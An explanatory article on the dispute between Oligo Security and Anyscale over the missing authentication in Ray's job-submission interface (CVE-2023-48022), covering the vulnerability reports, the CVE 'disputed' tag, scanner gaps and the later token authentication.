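# The dispute between Oligo Security and Anyscale over Ray's missing authentication (CVE-2023-48022)

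## Ray, its job-submission interface and the 2023 vulnerability reports

Ray is open-source software for running Python programs, especially machine-learning programs, on many computers at once. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Anyscale maintains it. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, Ray has since become a project of the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts the machine-learning library PyTorch.

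In 2023 security researchers reported that Ray did not check who was sending it work, so anyone who could reach a Ray cluster's control interface over a network could run programs on the cluster's machines. The missing check is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale replied that it had designed Ray this way and that whoever runs a cluster has to keep strangers off its network. In March 2024 the company Oligo Security reported that attackers were hijacking clusters open to the internet. Oligo argued that the dispute over the flaw's status had hidden it from the people at risk. Anyscale added an optional check in November 2025 and began turning it on by default in October 2026.

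### What Ray does

Training a large AI model, or answering queries with one, can take more memory and processing power than any single machine has. Ray joins machines into a Ray cluster, with one head node that coordinates the work and worker nodes that do most of the computing. The programmer writes ordinary Python and marks the functions that may run on other machines. Ray picks a machine for each call, runs the function there and returns the result. A marked function that keeps nothing between calls is a "task", and a process that keeps running on a worker and stores its state between calls is an "actor". Ray's developers say in its project description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, that the same code will run on a laptop or a cluster.

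The software is popular. Pepy.tech's *ray* page showed about 805 million total downloads in the autumn of 2026, with 15 million in the preceding 30 days. An unknown share came from automated build systems, so the total is a poor guide to the number of users. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023) named OpenAI, Spotify, Uber, Netflix and Instacart among the companies using Ray.

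Ray accepts whole programs, including operating-system commands, whereas a database accepts queries. Its developers cannot list in advance which programs are legitimate, because a user may want to do anything a computer can do. In documentation that Dark Reading quoted, Anyscale warned that Ray treats a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) exactly alike. Anyscale's position on this point has not changed. Saglam (2026), writing for the company about a later vulnerability in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explained that Ray's dashboard and job interface "deliberately execute" the code they receive.

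### One job, from laptop to worker node

A user who wants to run a Python script from a laptop on a Ray cluster in a data centre usually submits it through the Jobs API. The quickstart guide in Ray's documentation describes the steps.

The user puts the script in a directory and types a submit command that names the directory, the script and the cluster's address, which uses port 8265 by default. (A port number identifies which program on a machine should receive a message.) The command-line tool sends the job to that address as an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends to fetch a web page. The head node serves the Ray dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster, at the same address. According to Ray's overview of the Jobs API, each submission consists of an entrypoint command, such as an instruction to run the script, and a runtime environment, meaning the files and packages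 the script needs.

The head node accepts the request and starts the entrypoint command on itself unless the user specifies otherwise. Ray copies the user's directory to every node in the cluster and installs the required packages on the workers. When the script calls a marked function, Ray passes the call to a node that can run it. Ray sends the script's printed output back to the laptop. The user can later use the same interface to read the job's logs, check whether it is still running, or stop it.

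In 2023, Ray did not by default check who had sent an HTTP request to port 8265 before the head node acted on it. The head node started a stranger's job and sent its files to the workers, just as it did for the owner. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) found the same gap in a second route, Ray Client, which uses port 10001 by default and lets a Python program on another machine control the cluster directly. Today, on a cluster with token authentication switched on, a request without the cluster's shared secret gets error code 401 and a request with the wrong secret gets 403, according to Ray's *Token Authentication*.

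Users who followed the guide's suggestion for remote clusters had some protection. They opened a tunnel from port 8265 on the laptop to port 8265 on the head node, usually through SSH, a standard tool for encrypted remote login. SSH requires a key or password before it carries any traffic, but this check is part of the tunnel, not Ray. If an administrator has set the dashboard to listen on all of the head node's network addresses and no firewall protects it, a request sent directly to the dashboard bypasses the tunnel and is not checked.

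The word "dashboard" can mislead because it suggests a display. Amazon tells its cloud customers in *Ray Dashboard access and remote job submission* that the dashboard gives write access as well as read access. It says that anyone with access can submit jobs and change the state of the cluster, and that customers should control who can reach the dashboard.

### The security terms and the 9.8 score

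Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorization means deciding what that party may do. By default, Ray did neither. Bishop Fox noted that Ray's documentation included an optional mode, mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. An administrator who turned it on still could not give users different permissions, such as letting one view the dashboard but not submit jobs. People writing about the dispute often mix up the two terms. Bishop Fox classed the flaw as missing authentication and Oligo described a lack of authorization in the Jobs API, but both meant the same gap.

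Remote code execution means running one's own code on someone else's machine over a network. Security researchers usually rank it among the worst things a flaw can allow, since an attacker who can run code can often read the machine's data, use its processors and move on to other systems. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) described Ray as designed to provide "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service". An unprotected cluster could not check who had sent a request, so it could not distinguish legitimate use from an attack.

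A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, identified by a year and a number. MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs the catalogue, assigned CVE-2023-48022 to Ray's missing authentication. The record dates from 28 November 2023 and is tagged "disputed", which means that a party contests it. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details to CVE records, such as severity scores. These scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and rates 9.0 or higher as critical.

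CVE-2023-48022 has a score of 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the components that make the score so high. The attack works over a network, is not complex, and requires neither an account nor any action by a legitimate user. The possible damage to the system's secrecy, integrity and availability is high for all three. The score is below 10 only because the scorers treated the damage as confined to the vulnerable system.

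The 9.8 severity score describes the flaw in general, so it is the same for a cluster behind a strict firewall as for one open to the whole internet. Anyscale never denied that anyone who can reach port 8265 can run code, and the dispute was over who is responsible for restricting access to the port.

### Five reports and four fixes

Several researchers examined Ray in the summer of 2023, and their findings overlapped. Bishop Fox, which tests clients' systems by attacking them, notified Anyscale of three vulnerabilities on 28 August. Protect AI (2023), an AI security company, was collecting reports through its huntr programme, which pays outside researchers for finding flaws. It published its Ray findings on 16 November. Late in its 90-day waiting period, Bishop Fox learned that Protect AI had already reported two of its three findings to Anyscale.

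Bishop Fox and the independent researcher Sierra Haex both reported the missing authentication, Haex in two submissions to huntr during the same period. According to Bishop Fox, neither submission led to any action because Anyscale held that Ray was behaving as designed. Protect AI did not list the missing authentication as a vulnerability, although it published a working tool that used the job-submission technique. Security researchers therefore already disagreed about how to classify the gap before Oligo took it up.

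The descriptions in Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > RAY Project* and in Bishop Fox's advisory give the following picture of the five.

| CVE | What it was | Reported by | Fixed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6019 | Commands hidden in a web address ran on the machine hosting the dashboard | Protect AI | Yes |
| CVE-2023-6020 | Outsiders could read any file on the server through the dashboard's folder of static web files | Protect AI | Yes |
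| CVE-2023-6021 | Outsiders could read any file on the server through the interface for logs | Protect AI, Bishop Fox | Yes |
| CVE-2023-48022 | Ray accepted jobs without authentication | Bishop Fox, Sierra Haex | No |
| CVE-2023-48023 | Outsiders could make the dashboard send web requests on their behalf ("server-side request forgery") | Protect AI, Bishop Fox | Yes |

The four vulnerabilities that Anyscale fixed were also serious. Bishop Fox used the log flaw to get the private key that a cluster's nodes use to log in to one another, and the request forgery to get powerful credentials for the Amazon cloud account that hosted the cluster.

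Anyscale replied publicly on 30 November 2023. It fixed four of the five reported issues, two of them in Ray 2.8 before the CVE records were published. In an update to its advisory, Bishop Fox relayed Anyscale's statement that version 2.8.1, released the day after the reply, fixed the request forgery and the log flaw. That suggests the two earlier fixes were for CVE-2023-6019 and CVE-2023-6020. Anyscale did not change the fifth, saying it was neither a vulnerability nor a bug, but promised to add authentication in a future release.

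Bishop Fox's advisory at first swapped two CVE numbers, giving CVE-2023-48022 to the request forgery and CVE-2023-48023 to the missing authentication. It corrected the error on 4 December, but Dark Reading had already published an article with the numbers swapped. SecurityWeek had the right number for the request forgery. Anyscale fixed the request forgery and left the missing authentication open, but a reader relying on Dark Reading's numbers would conclude the reverse.

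### Oligo's report and the companies' interests

Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* (March 2024) credits Bishop Fox, Haex and Protect AI with the 2023 findings, including CVE-2023-48022. Oligo added evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaw and coined the name ShadowRay.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute. Anyscale sells a hosted version of Ray and, according to Ray's documentation, manages authentication for its customers automatically. People running the free software had to arrange that protection themselves. Anyscale therefore had less commercial reason to hurry to add authentication to the free software, although nothing in the record shows that sales considerations drove its decision, and news of hijacked clusters could also hurt a company built on Ray. Oligo sells software that monitors programs while they run. In its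 report, it argued that tools that inspect code before it runs will miss flaws like this one and that only runtime monitoring will catch them, and it ended by offering a briefing. Oligo's commercial interest is a reason to discount that recommendation somewhat, but it does not make the company's observations of compromised machines false.

The companies seem to contradict each other partly because they are talking about different users. In TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, an Anyscale spokesperson said that, to the company's knowledge, no Anyscale customers had reported malicious activity related to the flaw. Oligo had already stated that its findings did not concern Anyscale's paid products.

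Oligo thanked Anyscale's security team, writing that it had "responded quickly and cooperated fully", and praised the company's openness about the 2023 reports. The two companies agreed on how Ray behaved and that users should keep clusters off the open internet, but disagreed on whether the missing check counted as a vulnerability and what protection users should get by default.

### Timeline

- **28 August 2023:** Bishop Fox reports three vulnerabilities to Anyscale, including the missing authentication.
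- **16–27 November 2023:** Protect AI and then Bishop Fox publish their findings.
- **30 November 2023:** Anyscale announces fixes for four of the five flaws and declines to treat the fifth as a vulnerability.
- **26 March 2024:** Oligo reports attacks on exposed clusters. A day later Anyscale releases a tool with which users can check whether their cluster is exposed.
- **26 November 2025:** Anyscale releases Ray 2.52.0, which includes token authentication as an option.
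- **2 October 2026:** Ray 2.59.0 comes out, with token authentication on by default for local clusters. Ray's developers have set the same default for all clusters in version 2.61, which had not appeared by late November.

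## Anyscale's case for leaving authentication out, and how it changed

In its post of 30 November 2023, Anyscale called even the four issues it had fixed "bugs rather than vulnerabilities". Its case for leaving authentication out has four steps:

1. Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit, so running submitted code is not a malfunction.
2. Ray's security boundary, the line inside which software trusts every request and outside which it trusts none, lies outside the cluster. The dashboard is inside the line, and whoever runs the cluster must keep untrusted machines out.
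3. Anyone who can send the dashboard a request can therefore already run any code on the cluster, by design.
4. A flaw that lets such a person run code gives them no power they lacked, so it is not a vulnerability.

Anyscale's example was CVE-2023-6019, the flaw that let an outsider hide commands in a web address. The company agreed that this was clearly a bug, but pointed out that the same person could simply have submitted the commands as a job.

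Nobody in the dispute contests the first step, but it does not settle who may submit code. SSH also exists to run whatever its user types, but it requires a key or password first. The third step was true of Ray in 2023 only because Ray had no authentication. If Ray had required a secret, a person who could reach the dashboard but did not have the secret could not have submitted jobs, and the web-address flaw would have given that person a new ability. The third and fourth steps may explain why Anyscale did not call the other four flaws vulnerabilities, but they cannot justify leaving authentication out, because they depend on it being missing.

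The argument therefore depends mostly on its second step. Developers are entitled to decide where a program's security boundary lies, and many internal tools rely on the network around them for security. The decision is reasonable if users know about it and can keep strangers outside that boundary in practice.

Anyscale's second argument was that users might trust authentication too much. The company wrote that it had seriously considered adding it but held back for fear that users would end up with a "facade of security". Someone who sees a password prompt might feel safe opening the port to the internet, and would then be less secure than with a good firewall and no prompt. That could happen, but Anyscale gave no evidence of how often it would. Users may also wrongly assume that a dashboard with no login is harmless, and the hijacked clusters that Oligo found show that leaving out authentication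 did not make every user careful.

In the end, Anyscale conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as "defense in depth", an extra layer of protection in case another fails. It still advised organisations not to rely on that authentication.

### What the documentation told users

The NVD's note on CVE-2023-48022 gives Anyscale's view that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray's documentation already limited the software to a strictly controlled network. Anyscale wrote that warning before researchers complained, which makes its argument look less like an excuse.

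An early, undated version of Ray's *Security* page told users to run Ray on a secure network with no ports open to the public. It named unauthorised access to Redis, a database Ray then relied on, as the most common threat. The developers acknowledged that a secured network was "not always feasible" and offered an optional Redis password for clusters exposed to the internet where nobody could set up a firewall. They said the password did not replace a firewall. A commit message shows that they wrote the page and the password feature together.

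Ray's developers had therefore once offered a password, the kind of supplementary protection that Anyscale feared in 2023 would mislead people, and had dealt with that risk by explaining the password's limits. The early page told readers to keep Ray off public networks, but it did not mention the dashboard or job submission, so they would not have learned that a monitoring page could accept programs.

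The change history of Ray's *SECURITY.md*, the project's file of security instructions, begins on 11 January 2022. The developers next changed it on 26 March 2024, when they updated the security documentation "to be more precise about Ray Client, Dashboard, Jobs". Oligo published its report that day, after the edit had been proposed. GitHub numbers proposed changes in order, and this one has a lower number than some changes listed in Ray's *Releases* for version 2.10, which came out on 21 March. The edit was therefore not a response to the publication, but Oligo had contacted Anyscale beforehand, and its private report may have prompted the edit.

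The current security page states explicitly that anyone with access to the dashboard, the Jobs API or Ray Client can control the cluster. It makes "platform providers", who supply the machines, responsible for providing a controlled network, and developers responsible for running only code they trust. Much of the part about platform providers was already in a copy from spring 2024. The March 2024 edit concerned exactly those three services, so some of the explicit wording about them probably dates from after the 2023 reports.

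An undated exchange on Ray's forum, *Securing the Ray clusters*, suggests that users noticed the gap. Someone answering for the project wrote that securing clusters "is up to users" and agreed that the subject needed more documentation. On balance, Anyscale did warn users early about the network, but it is less clear whether it warned them in time about the dashboard.

### A private network with a browser on it

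The user on the forum was worried about access from inside the company, not from the internet. The company ran Ray in Amazon's cloud, and any colleague who knew the cluster's location could run code there, possibly with more account permissions than their own. The user wanted a username and password. Under Anyscale's argument, such a colleague counts as trusted because they are on the network.

A harder case was CVE-2025-62593, in November 2025, in which the untrusted party was a web page. Developers often run Ray on a laptop, where by default the dashboard accepts requests only from the laptop itself. But the laptop's browser runs code from every site the developer visits, and that code can try to send requests to other programs on the machine.

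A developer who opened a malicious page, or a page carrying a malicious advertisement, could end up running a stranger's commands. The attack had to get past two defences. Browsers have a same-origin policy, which restricts what a page from one site may exchange with another address. An attacker can get around it with DNS rebinding, which points the name of the attacker's site first to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's own machine, so that the browser treats the two as one site. Ray also rejected any request whose "User-Agent" label, the text a program sends to identify itself, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' labels do. According to Saglam, Firefox and Safari let a page's code change the label, as the web standard permits. Chrome does not, so the attack did not work there.

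OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), a copy of the project's advisory, gives a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and warns that an attacker could use the browser to reach Ray clusters elsewhere on a private company network. In *CVE-2025-62593*, the software company Red Hat rated the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical" because the attack needs a person to visit the page and needs DNS rebinding to succeed. A researcher at Oligo first suggested how to get past the label check. Jonathan Leitschuh, then at the security company Socket, worked out the full attack and reported it. The advisory attributes the flaw to the Ray team's "longstanding decision" not to authenticate requests.

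Anyscale accepted this report as a vulnerability. Saglam does not compare it with CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale's boundary argument gives a reason to treat the two differently. A page on the public internet is outside any boundary Anyscale had drawn, so the page's author gains a power that nobody granted. Ray's developers had also tried to keep browsers out, but their check failed. They knew it was fragile and described it in a code comment as "very weak, but hard for a browser to bypass". If any part of Ray gave users a facade of security, it was this check, which Anyscale had built in place of authentication.

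Without authentication, Ray's head node cannot distinguish a developer's request from one sent by a web page, because both come from inside the network boundary. Using network location as a substitute for identity therefore failed here, even on a setup that followed the documentation. Saglam advises developers to let the dashboard accept requests only from their own machine. This blocks other computers on the office network but not the browser, which is already on the machine.

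Ray 2.52.0 replaced the label check with controls based on where a browser request comes from. The developers soon had to strengthen these controls. According to a list of Ray's release tags, version 2.51.2, an update to the older release line, also improved the validation of browser requests. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Ray package* describes another gap, in which the dashboard blocked browser requests that create or change things but not those that delete them. A malicious page could therefore delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the part of Ray that runs models as online services. Authentication can refuse any request that lacks valid credentials, so it doesn't require developers to anticipate each kind of request as browser checks do.

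On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Federal civilian agencies had until 20 August to fix it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) attributed the three-day limit to the risk CISA saw in the flaw. Two days after the listing, Saglam called the listing accurate and told users of versions before 2.52.0 to upgrade. Upgrading is enough to remove the flaw, but Saglam also recommended token authentication, because a malicious page cannot read or guess the token. That protection holds even if the browser's rules or Ray's checks on browsers fail.

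### One shared secret

Token authentication arrived in the same release as the browser fix. The token is a shared secret that the user or an automatic tool creates before the cluster starts, and every node and client needs a copy. Ray's components check the token on each incoming request, as Saglam (2025) explained in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. The check covers the dashboard, the Jobs API, Ray Client and most traffic between nodes, but some communication between programs on the same node is exempt.

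A user pastes the token into the dashboard once, and the browser stores it in a cookie for up to 30 days. In Ray's design notes, the developers describe settings that stop code on a page from reading the cookie.

The token shows that the sender holds the secret but not who the sender is, so everyone with a copy has the same power over the cluster. Mutual TLS had the same limit. Administrators who run Ray on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines, can instead grant access to individual users.

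Ray's user guide to tokens lists other weaknesses:

- **No encryption.** Ray sends the token as readable text unless the administrator encrypts the connection by other means, such as SSH. Someone who can listen to the traffic can copy the token and use it.
- **No expiry.** A cluster keeps one token for its whole life. To shut out a former colleague who has a copy, the administrator has to restart the cluster with a new token.
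- **Plain storage.** By default the token sits unencrypted in a file in the user's home directory, so its safety depends on the file's permissions.

Ray's own programmers must also attach the authentication check by hand whenever they add a new service that uses HTTP. Forgetting to do so would leave that service open.

These limits give some support to Anyscale's old worry about false comfort, since someone who puts a token-protected cluster on the internet over an unencrypted connection may well feel safer than they are. But an attacker now has to intercept traffic or steal a file, whereas finding the open port is enough if the cluster has no authentication. The developers have put warnings about this risk next to the feature, much as they did with the Redis password.

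### From optional to default

Saglam's launch post of 21 November 2025 misleadingly said that token authentication would "ship as an opt-out to ease migration" and become the default later. The feature was in fact opt-in, meaning that it was off until a user turned it on. The plan to make it the default later makes sense only on that reading, and Saglam described it as opt-in in August 2026. A user who took "opt-out" literally and upgraded to 2.52.0 without changing any settings would still have had an open cluster. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats the default as a flaw in its own right.

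The release date of Ray 2.52.0 is a little uncertain. Anyscale gives 26 November 2025, the day the browser advisory came out, while piwheels, a site that repackages Python software for small computers, lists 21 November, the day of the launch post.

| Ray version | Release date | What happens if the user changes no settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52.0 | November 2025 | Token authentication is available but off |
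| 2.59 | 2 October 2026 | It is on when a script starts its own local cluster. A head node that a user starts by command uses it only if a token already exists. Remote clusters generally stay open unless someone sets it up |
| 2.61 | Not released by 29 November 2026 | It is on for every cluster |

The change from Ray 2.59 to 2.61 is larger than the phrase "local clusters first" suggests. In 2.59, if a user starts a head node from the command line without having created a token, the cluster runs without authentication and logs a warning. In 2.61, the same command will stop with an error before it starts anything. Oligo's findings concerned clusters that strangers could reach over the internet, and such clusters can still start without authentication until their owners upgrade to 2.61 or set up a token.

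Ray's development documentation describes the behaviour of version 2.61 as current, but the newest release on PyPI in late November 2026 was 2.60.1.

Turning the token check on for everyone overnight would have broken many working clusters whose owners had protected them properly by other means. Once the check is on everywhere, a worker node without the token cannot join its cluster, and a laptop without it cannot submit jobs. Monitoring tools that collect statistics from Ray will also need the token unless the administrator exempts them. This explains why the default is changing gradually, but not why Anyscale took two years to deliver even the optional version it had promised in November 2023.

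### What Anyscale gave up

Anyscale has not withdrawn the boundary argument. Ray's developers still write on the current security page that users must enforce isolation outside the cluster, and that a token does not replace a controlled network. Saglam made the same point in August 2026, adding that every machine and service inside the boundary is "in effect, authorized" to submit work. That is no longer literally true on a cluster with tokens switched on, where a machine without the token can reach the dashboard but can't get anything from it.

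In 2023 Anyscale said the missing authentication was not a bug. In the 2025 launch post, Saglam called it a "missing layer" and a gap to close, and wrote that relying on network access alone was enough for trusted environments but "not ideal" for shared or cloud-hosted ones. Anyscale's hosted service already authenticated its customers. Because the service has to tell customers apart, this doesn't contradict the company's case for leaving authentication out of Ray, but it does weaken the idea that a login would mostly mislead people.

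Anyscale no longer treats the risk of giving users a false sense of security as a reason to leave authentication out. It has not said that it was wrong about how users behave, and the warnings about encryption and firewalls show that it is still worried. From Ray 2.61, users who want to run without authentication, as in 2023, will have to disable it on every node and client, and the head node will log a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

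## What the "disputed" label means and why scanners missed the flaw

Part of Oligo's complaint in March 2024 was that scanners left out CVE-2023-48022 because its record was tagged "disputed". The tag is not an instruction to skip a flaw, though some scanners may have treated it that way. The vulnerability databases also had gaps that could have hidden the flaw even without the tag.

### What the tag means

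According to the NVD's *Understanding Vulnerability Detail Pages*, a CVE record may carry the "disputed" tag when one party disagrees with another's claim that a software issue is a vulnerability. The record stays public with its number, description and severity score. The NVD displays the tag, but the organisation responsible for the record controls it, which for Ray is MITRE.

The CVE Program (2022) had adopted its policy on disputes a year before MITRE published the Ray record. The policy allowed a record to be contested by its vendor, its maintainer, or a third party with "a valid point of view". In one of the policy's examples, which resembles Ray's case, a researcher reports a flaw, the developer believes that the software is "behaving as intended", and there is too little information to prove either right. With Ray, though, both sides agreed on the facts, so more information would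 not have settled the dispute.

Under the policy, the objector sends its reasons to the CVE Numbering Authority responsible for the record, the organisation permitted to issue CVE numbers in that area. The authority has three business days to acknowledge the objection and normally five more to decide whether the dispute is valid. Anyone who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the bodies that supervise numbering authorities. If the dispute is valid but the authority will not change its record, a backup authority adds the tag and the reasons for it. "Valid" seems to mean that the objection deserves a place in the record, not that the objector is right. An older guide, the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, starts from the idea that one person's vulnerability is "another person's intended functionality".

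MITRE's CVE description, reproduced in NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), includes Anyscale's argument that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". MITRE later added that users within such a network can choose to use token authentication in version 2.52.0 and later.

A disputed record differs from a rejected one, which the numbering authority has withdrawn. The disputed tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE Program's podcast, We Speak CVE. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley found that 126 of about 31,100 CVE records with 2023 numbers, or 0.4%, were still disputed in January 2026. Another 17 had gone from disputed to rejected. Beardsley took the tag as a sign that people disagree and suggested that security teams read up on disputed entries,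 since there are few enough to study in a few days. By the same reasoning, a scanner that hides all of them saves its users little work.

### From a CVE record to an alert

A dependency scanner does not look at a running cluster. It works from lists:

1. It reads which packages a program uses and in which versions, for example Ray 2.9.3.
2. It fetches vulnerability records from one or more databases.
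3. It looks for records that match the package's name and version.
4. It applies filters, which may drop entries that are disputed, minor or without a fix.
5. It shows an alert for each remaining match, usually with a safe version to upgrade to.

A scanner could miss the Ray flaw at any step after listing a project's packages. Oligo reported that Google's OSV database did not include the flaw in early 2024. OSV's entries now show a publication date of 28 November 2023, but that date comes from the records they copy, so it does not contradict Oligo. One OSV entry, *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), copies an advisory from the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub sends software projects automatic alerts only for advisories it has reviewed, and it did not review this one until 30 September 2025.

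A scanner that did fetch the CVE record might still have failed to match it. The record's machine-readable product and version fields both contain "n/a". Only the description, which MITRE wrote for people, names Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two versions in Bishop Fox's advisory. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later filled in the missing fields but listed the same two versions. A scanner that matched only those versions would have cleared Ray 2.7 and 2.9, which also accepted jobs without authentication. The newest version was 2.10 when Oligo published its report, so a team that had kept Ray up to date could miss a warning that a team on 2.8.0 received.

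It is harder to establish how many tools filtered the flaw out because of the tag. Some showed disputed entries. GitLab's *Indicate on the Vulnerability page if a vulnerability has been disputed* relays a request from a customer whose dependency scanner reported such entries without marking them as disputed. *what does disputed mean in the vulnerability details*, from the scanner company SOOS, explains that its tool shows them with a flag. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require members of the programme to display both the tag and the explanation. Oligo's claim is plausible for some tools, but too broad if it means scanners in general.

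A scanner that flagged the flaw could not recommend an upgrade, because Anyscale had not changed Ray's behaviour. Some teams set their scanners to skip flaws without a fix, since developers can't clear those alerts by upgrading. The remedy for this flaw was a firewall, which a package manager can't install.

The entries have improved since 2024, but not by much:

| Database entry, late 2026 | Ray versions listed as affected | Kind of flaw | Sign of the dispute |
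|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record, MITRE's part | None in the fields software reads | Not given | Tag and Anyscale's note |
| CVE record, CISA's addition | 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 | Server-side request forgery | None of its own |
| OSV's copy of the CVE record | 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 | Not given | "Disputed" field and Anyscale's note |
| GitHub's advisory, copied by OSV | All up to 2.49.2 | Server-side request forgery; use of functions from an untrusted source | Anyscale's note |

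GitHub's advisory covers the most versions, but its upper limit could mislead readers into thinking that Ray 2.50 fixed the problem. Ray had no token authentication until 2.52.0. The reviewer probably entered the newest version available in September 2025, and nobody has raised the limit since.

The NVD and CISA still classify the flaw as server-side request forgery, which describes CVE-2023-48023, one of the four flaws Anyscale fixed. The mistake may come from Bishop Fox's first advisory, which swapped the two CVE numbers. Anyone who searches these entries by category for missing authentication will not find the Ray flaw, and readers who trust the category may think Anyscale has fixed it.

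CISA's addition also gives an out-of-date exploitation status. It lists only "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that someone has published a working method. CISA made that assessment on 29 March 2024, three days after Oligo reported hijacked clusters. A team that uses this status to rank its alerts by known attacks would rank the flaw too low.

### One cluster, two scanners

Suppose a team runs Ray 2.60.1 on cloud machines. Someone starts the head node from the command line without creating a token and sets the dashboard to listen on all network addresses, with no firewall in front of it. Ray logs a warning and starts without authentication.

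The team's dependency scanner finds Ray 2.60.1 in the package list. It checks the GitHub advisory, which covers versions up to 2.49.2, and OSV's other entry, which covers only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. Neither matches, so it reports nothing about the missing authentication. It would give the same result if the team had turned on token authentication, because that setting does not appear in a package list. If the team had run version 2.49.2 behind a strict firewall, the scanner could have raised a critical alert.

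A network scanner connects to the machines themselves. It finds port 8265 open, recognises the Ray dashboard and sends a harmless request without credentials. A cluster with token authentication on would reject the request, but this one answers normally, so the scanner reports an open dashboard regardless of the Ray version.

That result depends on where the scanner runs. A firewall will block a scanner on the internet, but one on the office network may still reach the dashboard. The team also has to give the scanner the right addresses, and can easily forget a cluster set up for a week-long experiment.

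Such checks were available soon after Oligo's report. Anyscale released its own tool for finding exposed clusters the next day, and Tenable, a maker of network scanners, had a check for the flaw in April 2024. A team that scanned its network with an up-to-date tool could therefore find the flaw, even though many tools that read package lists missed it.

### Oligo's "shadow vulnerability"

Oligo called the Ray flaw a "shadow vulnerability", its term for a weakness that attackers can exploit but that scanners relying on vulnerability databases do not report. The term describes a gap in the tools rather than a kind of programming error. One scanner can therefore miss a flaw that another reports, and a scanner that missed it can start reporting it after someone corrects a database.

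Defenders have no public information about an undisclosed flaw, but Bishop Fox had published the Ray flaw four months before Oligo's report. A misconfiguration is a user's mistake in setting up a product, such as opening port 8265 to the internet against the documentation's advice. Anyscale considered that the real fault in the hijacked clusters. An insecure default leaves a product unsafe until the user changes a setting. Ray 2.52.0 fits that description because its token check was off by default. Earlier versions don't fit it well because they had no token check to turn on.

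In 2025, Oligo accepted that Ray's behaviour is safe in a trusted environment, which narrows the company's own term. If so, a list of packages can never show whether a particular cluster is in danger, because that depends on who can reach the cluster. With better database entries, more teams would have received alerts in 2024, including teams whose clusters were already safe. Those extra alerts might still have been useful, since they would have prompted people to check their firewalls.

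Oligo also acknowledged that vulnerability databases now list the CVE. By Oligo's own definition, the flaw is no longer a shadow vulnerability for a scanner that uses those databases and finds an old version of Ray. It remains one for Ray 2.50 and later, at least where the scanner relies on the entries in the table above. The term is a useful warning about gaps in what tools cover, but it doesn't settle whether Ray had a vulnerability.

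### The CVE that lasted six days

On 26 November 2025, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and can issue CVE numbers, tried to cover newer versions of Ray by issuing CVE-2025-34351 for Ray 2.52.0. It described the default configuration as insecure because token authentication stayed off unless the user enabled it, which let anyone with network access run code on the cluster. VulnCheck noted that Anyscale planned to change the default.

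On 2 December VulnCheck withdrew the entry at MITRE's request. The notice, which NVD reproduces, cites the dispute policy and concludes that the entry "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". That model is Anyscale's position that a cluster belongs on a trusted network. A later edit gave the entry's conflict with CVE-2023-48022 as another reason. The notice does not identify who objected.

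VulnCheck had a good case under the CVE Program's rules. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) state that insecure default settings "SHOULD be determined to be Vulnerabilities", where "should" marks a recommendation. The revision history lists no change to that recommendation before the 2026 edition. Numbering authorities could also treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, although the same rule let them keep the old number.

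The programme's definition of a vulnerability supports both sides. One part covers a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's secrecy, integrity or availability, which plainly includes an open Ray cluster. The other part covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". If that means Anyscale's policy, under which everyone who can reach the dashboard is trusted, a stranger who submits a job does not violate it. MITRE's reasoning fits this second part, and it gives a vendor that writes down a security model a large say in what counts as a flaw in its own product.

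Anyscale made much the same argument about the 2023 record, but that record remains published. According to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), a workshop participant observed that a company cannot block a CVE. If the company declines to write one, someone else will, and the company can then dispute the result. Developers do not always consider the "disputed" tag enough. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, objected in February 2024 when MITRE marked a curl report as disputed instead of rejecting it. MITRE then rejected the report, and Stenberg learned of the rejection from someone in a discussion thread.

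MITRE's two reasons for withdrawing VulnCheck's entry are hard to reconcile. If Anyscale's security model means there is no vulnerability, that argument also applies to the 2023 record. The security model was irrelevant if the new entry merely repeated the old one, since the issue already had a valid number. I think overlap is the better reason, because two numbers for nearly the same problem would confuse people and the older one was already widely used.

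The CVE Program revised its dispute policy in July 2025 after people complained that the process felt like a "black box", according to its *CVE Announce* (2025). But VulnCheck's entry carries only a short notice, so outsiders still have to guess why MITRE treated the two Ray records differently. According to the minutes of a CVE Board (2026) meeting about another, anonymised dispute, deciding what is a vulnerability can be "complex and ambiguous", and clearer written reasons would probably prevent misunderstandings.

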